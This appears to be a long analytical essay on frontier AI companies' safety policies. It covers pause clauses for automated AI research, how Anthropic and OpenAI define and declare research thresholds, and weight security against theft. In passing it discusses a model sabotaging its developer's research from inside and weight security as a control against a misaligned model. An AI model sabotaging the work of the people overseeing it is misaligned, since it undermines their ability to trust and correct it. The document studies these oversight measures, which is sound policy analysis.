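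The May 2026 forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that the Critical threshold is too permissive and contains a "built-in escape hatch". It recommends a halt once models can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. This would give OpenAI a numerical threshold instead of a descriptive one, but the post adds little to what Hubinger said about the harder problem of what should end the halt.

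### Who decides

The final decision on whether to stop rests with people inside the company that would lose money by stopping. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold, whether the safeguards were adequate and whether an interim measure would do instead. The officer also interpreted the policy, which would have included resolving the conflict between the footnote and the broader promise to restrict scaling.

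If the two decided to proceed, they first had to share the decision and the supporting reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. This gave the board a chance to object, but the procedure did not require its approval.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group aims for measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for most safeguards, but at the Critical level it gives the group a reason to look for the smallest part of development to halt.

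Both companies gave employees some way to notice if leaders ignored the policy. Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously and shared summaries of its capability and safeguards reports with them. It also planned exercises to practise pausing training and promised to prepare staff for the possibility of such pauses. OpenAI staff can raise concerns about violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations. These rules would make it harder for a leader to skip a stop clause quietly, but they don't give anyone outside the leadership the power to invoke one.

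OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing only when the company thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. The forum post's proposal would instead have an independent body measure whether a model has reached the threshold.

### How many policies cover AI research

METR reviewed the twelve policies that companies had published by March 2025, looking for commitments to halt if dangerous abilities appear before the company can put appropriate mitigations in place. It found that eight policies had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had both. Amazon and the South Korean company Naver had conditions only for deployment, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had them only for development. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had neither.

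A company's own researchers may still have the model after a halt to deployment, so the more relevant policies are those that provide for halting development and also list automated AI research as a danger. According to METR's findings, the five companies with such policies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft. Amazon listed automated research but had conditions only for halting deployment. Meta and G42 would halt development, but G42's policy covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta's covered only those and chemical weapons.

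The count of five is also an upper limit. A company can list AI research as a danger and still write its stop clause with weapons in mind, as Anthropic largely did when it made security sufficient for training to continue. METR also recorded whether a policy had such conditions but not how firm they were, so it counted a company that might pause the same as one that will. Its entry for OpenAI is based on the 2023 framework, which OpenAI replaced the month after METR's review with a version that has the weaker wording about specified safeguards.

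The only element that METR found in all twelve policies was an intention to update the policy over time.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another comparison, published in December 2025 by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and colleagues, used a more demanding test. It scored twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common failings was that companies did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development.

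Campos had long favoured that standard, but the companies had never adopted it, which partly explains the low totals. The finding about pauses depends less on the choice of standard. It is also consistent with METR's count, because a company can promise to halt when its safeguards are inadequate without specifying which ability would make them inadequate.

### The versions that apply at the end of 2026

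Anthropic's section 6.2 lapsed in February 2026, when the company moved to version 3 of its policy and dropped the promise to pause training.

OpenAI is changing its rules. In the 2025 framework, it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. On 18 August 2026 the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, still using the 2025 definition.

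In May 2026, OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with laws such as the European Union's AI Act. This did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said it would continue to use and develop for its own approach to the most serious risks. It is less clear how binding OpenAI considers that approach. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, described the Preparedness Framework as a guide for planning what the company would do.

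OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, may lead to a more important change. In it, OpenAI says a company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

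The September proposal would reverse the default in the 2025 framework, under which training continues unless the company finds that a model has reached a threshold. A run would instead stop unless the company had written down why it was safe to continue, so the company would gain nothing by delaying a declaration about the model's abilities. How often training stopped would depend on the quality of these documents. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

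By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. The review before staff use addresses a point that the 2025 entry for self-improvement left open. Google DeepMind had made a similar change in September 2025, when the third version of its framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

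The table sets out the clauses themselves, with the date of each text.

| Text | What stops | What allows work to resume | Who decides | Does it cover AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Development and deployment of the model, in the extreme case | No condition stated; applies if mitigations cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Each company | Only if the company sets a threshold for it |
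| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | Training of equally or more capable models; deployment, or storage of the weights, if interim measures fail | ASL-3 security for training; required safeguards or equivalent interim measures for the existing model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, at AI R&D-4; no detailed clause for AI R&D-5 |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement, April 2025 | No halt to development | Not applicable; requires High security controls | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Yes |
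| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | "Further development"; internal use not mentioned | Specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0, February 2025 (third version September 2025) | Possibly deployment or further development | Adequate mitigations | Google DeepMind | Yes |
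| Meta, 2025 | Development | No condition stated; applies if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta | No separate threshold; covers cyber, chemical and biological risks |

### A halt, a pause or more safeguards

None of these texts commits a developer to stop permanently once AI can automate AI research. Meta's clause and the Seoul sentence come closest to an indefinite halt, but both apply only when a company concludes that it cannot mitigate a risk from its own product. Neither applies specifically to research automation, although a signatory of the Seoul commitments could set a threshold for it.

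In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training under certain conditions. Once the company had ASL-3 security in place for any reason, including the risk from weapons, reaching AI R&D-4 would have required it to write an affirmative case but not to pause under section 6.2. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording kept a pause as one possible response.

OpenAI's entry for the Critical level is also a conditional pause, and it explicitly covers AI research. On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI has to stop until it has a standard and then meet that standard as it continues, while on a lenient reading it has to stop only until it has written the standard down. At the High level, OpenAI promises only added safeguards. It could therefore continue under tighter security throughout the period when models do the work of research engineers, and the stop clause would apply only once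 the models no longer needed the engineers.

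## How the research threshold is defined and declared crossed

A stop clause has no effect until the company declares that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. In 2026 its models came close enough to the threshold for its exact wording to matter.

### From one threshold to two

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2024) set a single research threshold that a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute. A model might replace a junior researcher yet do little to speed up overall progress if the company was short of chips or good ideas. The safeguards were still much the same for both. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security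 and expected to require protection against states as well, especially for dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold in two in March 2025. AI R&D-4 now covered automating the work of a junior researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered dramatic acceleration. The first ability was no harder to reach than before, but Anthropic now required weaker safeguards once a model reached it, leaving protection against states until AI R&D-5.

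### Ruling the threshold out

In both versions, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If the company could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

Anthropic repeated its full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of smaller improvements had built up. Its staff were to test models without their safety training, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. They were also to give the models the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker might use, and to forecast whether the results would improve before the next round. Their report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision.

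Anthropic also treated a model as below the threshold if tests showed that it could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help, since a model that failed at those could hardly automate research. But by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning that they scored too near the top for the tests to show that a model was below the threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its own staff.

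On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports cover the danger of a model undermining the company's work, and Anthropic published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

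People who work with a model every day probably know more about whether it could replace a colleague than a saturated test can show. But 16 employees are a small sample, and they work for the company whose plans depend on the answer. Under the policy then in force, enough doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold should have counted as a crossing.

Treating the AI R&D-4 threshold as crossed when in doubt would have required fairly little more of Anthropic, which already had ASL-3 protections and a sabotage report that covered part of what an affirmative case needs. Doing the same for AI R&D-5 would have required far more because that threshold calls for stricter security.

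Anthropic never had to apply the rule to AI R&D-5. Two weeks after the announcement, it replaced both thresholds with version 3.0 of its safety policy. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company had found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it, which it called a "zone of ambiguity".

### Twice the productivity or twice the progress

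Under a new test in Version 3.0, acceleration counted as dramatic if AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the first meaning, a doubling of progress in "aggregate capabilities".

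Anthropic's example shows how demanding that is. If computing power grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years would bring 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving 81-fold growth in one year.

Suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive, and methods therefore improve twice as fast. The methods become nine times as effective in one year instead of two, while the supply of chips still only triples each year.

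| Case | Growth in computing power | Gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| Progress twice as fast | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

The rate in the last column is the logarithm of the year's growth divided by the logarithm of 9. In the second case it is log 27 / log 9 = 1.5, so the company would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but would be only halfway to it on the progress reading. To reach 81-fold growth without more chips, it would have to improve its methods at three times the normal rate.

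Even 1.5 is on the high side, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run. If doubling their productivity made methods improve only 1.4 times as fast, effective compute would grow about 14-fold and the overall rate would be about 1.2.

The difference mattered that same April, because on the productivity reading Anthropic would probably have had to declare the threshold crossed. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a productivity gain of about fourfold, which Anthropic did not expect to speed up progress by the same factor. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Lines of code per engineer had risen even more, to eight times the earlier level by the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

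Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. Its interpretation also fits the danger better, because more research activity makes safeguards fall behind only if models also improve faster. But a reader of the February text could not have known which meaning the company would choose.

Under Version 3.1, Anthropic would also reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher.

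### The July revision

In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the acceleration test again. The April version compared the actual rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to research. The July version also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI made a significant contribution, measured over at least three generations of models.

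The April and July wordings can give different results if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose that without AI's help, growth in effective compute would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year, and that AI keeps it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which might have counted as a crossing under the April wording. It does not count under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that the threshold is supposed to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady rate could be a reason to expect that rate to continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

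The definition also became slightly stricter. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but in July the trend had to seem likely to do so.

A larger difference from the 2024 and 2025 policies is the burden of proof. Anthropic now considers the research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, and it no longer has to act as though a model has crossed the threshold when the evidence is unclear. For sabotage, it kept an approach closer to the old one, with a separate threshold that applies once it is plausible that a model could do serious and irreversible damage.

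The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, but they now base it on a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review.

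### The determinations of autumn 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold but said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. The public version described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic reportedly thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

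METR read the private version as part of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

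METR's estimate for the autumn was similar. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main result was that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

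Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Days later, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, Anthropic again determined that its model did not cross the threshold. There was little dispute about whether the model could replace the research staff. METR (2026) had tested it in September and found it substantially better than the previous model at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

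Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, accepted Anthropic's decision on biological weapons but objected to its decision on acceleration, since METR had just estimated an acceleration of about 1.9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) described such assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and it then decides whether they have gone up enough. He thought this process usually led to good decisions.

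There is a case for Anthropic's finding even on METR's central figures. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would now be 1.2, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The July wording requires progress to have doubled relative to both the earlier rate and the rate without AI, and in this example it has doubled only relative to the earlier rate. METR's evidence also came largely from well-defined tasks, while the policy is about capabilities in aggregate.

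However, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that the company thought a doubling was possible in the near term.

Because some estimates are above two and others are below it, the result depends on the burden of proof. The 2025 rule would have required Anthropic to show that a crossing was unlikely, which it could hardly have done with evidence like this. Under the 2026 rule, Anthropic only had to be unconvinced that a crossing had happened.

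### What followed

Anthropic did not pause. On the day it announced the model, it released Fable 5.2, the version with stronger safeguards against misuse, to all users, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Declaring the threshold crossed would not necessarily have led to a pause either. Under version 3.4, it would have required outside review of any Risk Report on the model that had significant redactions. It would also have triggered two promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. If it had strong evidence that every rival with such a model could make that argument, it would delay until its own protections were as good as theirs. Otherwise, Anthropic would "strongly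 consider" pausing but has not promised to.

### The incentive not to find a crossing

The more a company would lose by declaring the threshold crossed, the more reason its leaders have to delay, and they can do so without lying or suppressing a result. When the evidence is a staff survey or an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, they can ask for another test, or give more weight to the reasons for doubt, and still believe they are being careful.

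Karnofsky, who admitted to feeling this pressure at Anthropic, did not think that the company had made any unreasonable calls as a result.

An admission like this from a senior employee is good evidence that the pressure was real. His assurance about the outcome is weaker evidence, because he had an interest in it and because each decision could be reasonable even if the close ones all went the same way. Since February 2026, Anthropic has twice revised the acceleration test in ways that made a crossing harder to declare, and each time gave a sensible reason. The July revision took effect a week before the date on which, in METR's view, its models had plausibly crossed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic timed the revision to avoid declaring a crossing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was made to correct the test or because it was convenient.

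Some of Anthropic's actions went against this incentive. It admitted in February that it was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4, and it gave METR the private estimates that METR used to question Anthropic's conclusion. The warning to investors is harder to interpret, because a company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose what may soon happen to it.

Reducing the burden that follows a crossing should ease the pressure not to declare one, and Anthropic did this when it tied its promises to delay to its competitors' behaviour. But declarations become more honest this way partly because less depends on them. In version 3.4, Anthropic mentions another option, adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards. The company would then face a series of smaller burdens and have less reason to resist each one. It has not yet added such thresholds for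 AI research.

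## Weight security as a condition for continuing

Once a company declares that a model has crossed a research threshold, it has to show that it can protect the model's weights from theft. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, security was the only safeguard whose absence would clearly have stopped training at AI R&D-4, and OpenAI sets security requirements at both of its levels for AI self-improvement. How long such a condition could delay a developer depends mostly on which attackers the developer has to keep out. Keeping criminals out takes money and staff, but a developer may need years to secure the weights against a determined state.

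### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it, which is most of the cost of having one. A study of weight theft by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, though prices have changed since.

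A stolen model that gives good advice on weapons is dangerous, but its abilities stay the same until somebody trains it further. A stolen automated researcher can do much of that training itself. The thief could use it to build a better model, then use that model to build the next, without any of the original developer's safeguards. This would take a large number of chips, so a government with its own data centres would gain much more than a criminal gang, which is a good reason to worry about states in particular at the research thresholds.

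Theft would also undermine a pause, because the thief would keep developing the stolen model while the developer stopped training to finish its safeguards.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, gave another reason for strict security in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025). He argued that once AI agents do a company's research, the company can't rule out that its models will soon help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it has to protect them as if they might.

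Securing the weights would not protect everything of value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the methods and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a spy might learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An automated researcher would presumably produce such insights faster than people do, so a company could meet its weight security standard and still leak much of what the model had discovered.

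Weight security can protect against the model itself as well as against thieves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it among the "blocking interventions" in its chapter on misalignment.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 ways of stealing weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has the protections of SL1 through SL3.

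| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, close monitoring, two independent layers of security |
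| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks except for production use, eight independent layers |

The same governments are the potential attackers at SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 they want the weights more. According to RAND, the leading states can each carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful.

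No level guarantees complete safety. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to thwart the attackers each is meant to stop, but says only that a developer at SL5 could plausibly claim to do so. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success (a made-up figure) and an attacker made fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A developer has to keep the weights safe for as long as they are worth stealing, and it can't take them back after a leak.

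The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued about the details of SL3. For higher levels, they disagreed about what security could achieve. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, but others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

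### Which level the research thresholds require

Painter said in 2025 that RAND's study had strongly influenced many companies' policies. Anthropic's standards resemble RAND's levels, although the numbers don't match exactly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security, which is close to SL3, at the AI R&D-4 threshold. The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that target many organisations broadly. It did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten private groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

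Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5. It described this security only as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries", which could mean SL4 or SL5. Anthropic planned to publish more detail about ASL-4 later, and thought that AI R&D-5 might need even stronger security.

The length of a pause would depend heavily on whether the company had to reach SL4 or SL5. SL4 would be expensive and would slow researchers down, but RAND did not call it impossible. SL5 would better match the danger, because a leading state might make it a top priority to steal a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress. But a company that had not yet defined its standard could choose SL4 and resume much sooner.

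OpenAI has left itself a similar choice, because its entry for Critical self-improvement requires the company to specify adequate security controls but does not define which attackers those controls must stop.

### Whether protection against states could be ready in time

RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the highest security level, "is currently not possible." It did not consider SL5 impossible in principle, and had deliberately left out measures that would need new scientific research or might never work. But some of the equipment did not exist yet, including specialised secure hardware that would let a company run a model for customers without exposing its weights. RAND expected developers to need help from the national security community, and thought some of the work, such as rethinking how they build data centres, might take years.

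The 2026 RAND study similarly concluded that keeping know-how from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. These restrictions would be severe for a research company.

Anthropic was more optimistic in May 2025, when it wrote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it believed all the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky judged that protecting the weights against states within about two years would require a pause, potentially for years, or a comparable sacrifice, such as deploying models only in very limited settings.

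These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic had not said how long the work would take. If state-proof security took five years from the start of 2026, and a model crossed AI R&D-5 at the start of 2028, both statements would be true, and the formula for a conditional pause would give a three-year wait. If Anthropic had chosen SL5 and the missing equipment never became available, the pause would have had no end. Taken literally, the security condition at AI R&D-5 was a promise to stop for a long time, though Anthropic never described it that way.

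A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that the US government used Claude to process classified information, presumably on very secure servers, and asked why Anthropic couldn't keep the weights only there. The reply was that copies also sat in many data centres connected to the internet. Removing those would shut down the consumer product and, by the respondent's estimate, cost Anthropic 99% of its income.

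The first reader then suggested using protected servers only for advanced AI research. This suits an automated researcher better than most models, because its main users are the company's own staff and the company need not sell access to it. But the reply was that building enough protected computing capacity would halt frontier training for months, if not years. Another commenter doubted that even the controls governments use for secret material would be enough, given how often states steal such material from each other.

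Smaller developers would have an even harder time. Painter heard from people at start-ups that reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One said that meeting the proposed security requirements might require the whole team to stop all other work.

Under the kind of conditional pause Painter described, the mitigations for a model that can automate AI research might include state-level security or arguments about control and alignment "that might not be technically possible even today". Painter also thought developers would very likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because somebody else was doing so. In that case, Painter wanted companies to say openly that they were no longer managing the risk adequately. If several admitted this and named the rules they wished everyone had to follow, governments might impose those rules.

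A condition that no company can meet could still be useful as a public statement of what safety would require, but only if the company that set it keeps it public when it becomes inconvenient.

### Whether Anthropic should have known

Habryka answered Karnofsky's post with "I told you so". He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him at events and in conversation that the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it fell short. He had some amateur experience in computer security and thought this was absurd, and he predicted that Anthropic would change the ASL-4 requirements before it had to meet them. By his account, employees told him to defer to the company's security expert, who they said believed Anthropic was on track.

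He argued that attackers have had the advantage over defenders for decades, and that almost no large computing project has ever kept out a determined state. Anyone in the field could have foreseen that Anthropic would have to wreck its business or rewrite the promise.

This is one person's account of private conversations, but Karnofsky's post supports part of it. Karnofsky had himself thought that protecting weights against states would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He went along with the requirement partly because he expected companies to object to anything they could not do, and partly because AI progress might be slower. He also thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable, starting work on it, and trying to "figure something out" later if no regulation had arrived.

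Habryka thought the promise had done harm in the meantime. When people told him it was important to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China would steal the weights. They replied that this couldn't be right, since Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He argued that some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how hard it was to protect the weights.

In 2023, Habryka had the opposite reason for doubting that security would cause a pause. He thought Anthropic could meet the next level's requirements whenever it chose to pay for them. Together, his two predictions imply that a security requirement stops anyone only in a narrow range of cases, where it is too hard to meet on time but easy enough that waiting looks better than changing the policy.

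The requirements affected Anthropic's work even without a pause. According to Karnofsky, the ASL-3 standard led to a concerted effort across the company, with more security staff and more attention to the weights. Much of it went into limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. This works because frontier models are enormous while the text they produce is small. A thief who could copy only one megabyte a second would need about 23 days to remove two terabytes of weights, which gives the company time to notice. (RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought that they would hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves.)

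The ASL-4 requirement did not have the same effect. Karnofsky wrote that staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope they would not have to meet the standard soon. He concluded that a target motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable. That seems right for a company that wants better security this year, but a standard chosen because the company can reach it may not be high enough to keep out a state attacker.

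### The May 2025 change on insiders

A company can also revise a security standard shortly before having to meet it. Anthropic did this with ASL-3 on 14 May 2025, when it replaced version 2.1 of its policy with version 2.2.

The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all insiders who were either state-compromised or sophisticated. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

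In the footnote, "sophisticated" describes any insider who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, largely regardless of skill. The standard still applied to employees with neither kind of access, but no longer to the people best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and thought this more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so Anthropic judged that they added little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it worried about a model sabotaging the company's work from the inside, and wrote that this danger generally did not depend on theft.

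One objection to the first reason is that a single employee can publish the weights, and then anyone with the necessary computers can use the model without safeguards. By RAND's count, a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice.

Reducing the risk from insiders is a key goal of SL3, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. Many protections against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as employees or take over employees' devices. After the amendment, ASL-3 was therefore weaker than SL3 in one of the main ways SL3 differs from the level below.

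Anthropic's second reason is more persuasive, since stronger weight security does not stop a model from sabotaging the research it has been given. But if theft was not the main danger at AI R&D-4, it is hard to see why section 6.2 made permission to keep training depend on security alone.

The timing also invites suspicion because, in the same month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections and released Claude Opus 4 under them (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Karnofsky later wrote that people at the company had disagreed about what the standard was for. Some believed it should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without its limits on outgoing data. Habryka argued that the ASL-4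 requirements and some of the ASL-3 text had never been achievable.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic would probably have missed the standard under the stricter reading. The older wording supports that reading fairly well. If Anthropic had missed the standard, Section 6.2 would have required interim measures for Opus 4 and a halt to training any equally capable model. The amendment removed that possibility by bringing forward the date when the last safeguard was ready. It may also have been an honest correction of a standard that required more than Anthropic intended. Either way, Anthropic changed the requirement when it was about to apply, which is when such a promise is supposed to matter most.

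Under version 2.2, failing to protect the weights from an employee with access would no longer count as a failure to meet ASL-3, but Anthropic promised further work on insider protections in preparation for higher levels. In October 2024, it had published non-binding plans to end standing high-level access to the weights, require several people to approve access, and hire outside experts to simulate attacks by employees.

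### Security goals in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which are now set out in a roadmap of public goals. Most of these goals have less at stake than a halt to training. According to Blockchain News, the security goals included "moonshot" information security research projects and thorough records of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of insider threats. Protection against insiders therefore returned to Anthropic's plans as a goal, no longer as a condition for continuing.

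By 2 April, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) had marked the goal of launching the moonshot projects as complete, because the company had chosen two and begun work on them. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the two projects. Anthropic has much more control over starting a project than over keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so it can meet goals like this on schedule without being close to SL5.

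Anthropic says the goals may change, but that it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't meet them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that these were "public goals" and not commitments, although he had no objection in principle to a company having both. Karnofsky expected embarrassment and annoyed managers to provide enough incentive. He admitted this incentive was weaker than the threat of having to stop training, and that it was an open question whether the roadmap would work as well as the old promises.

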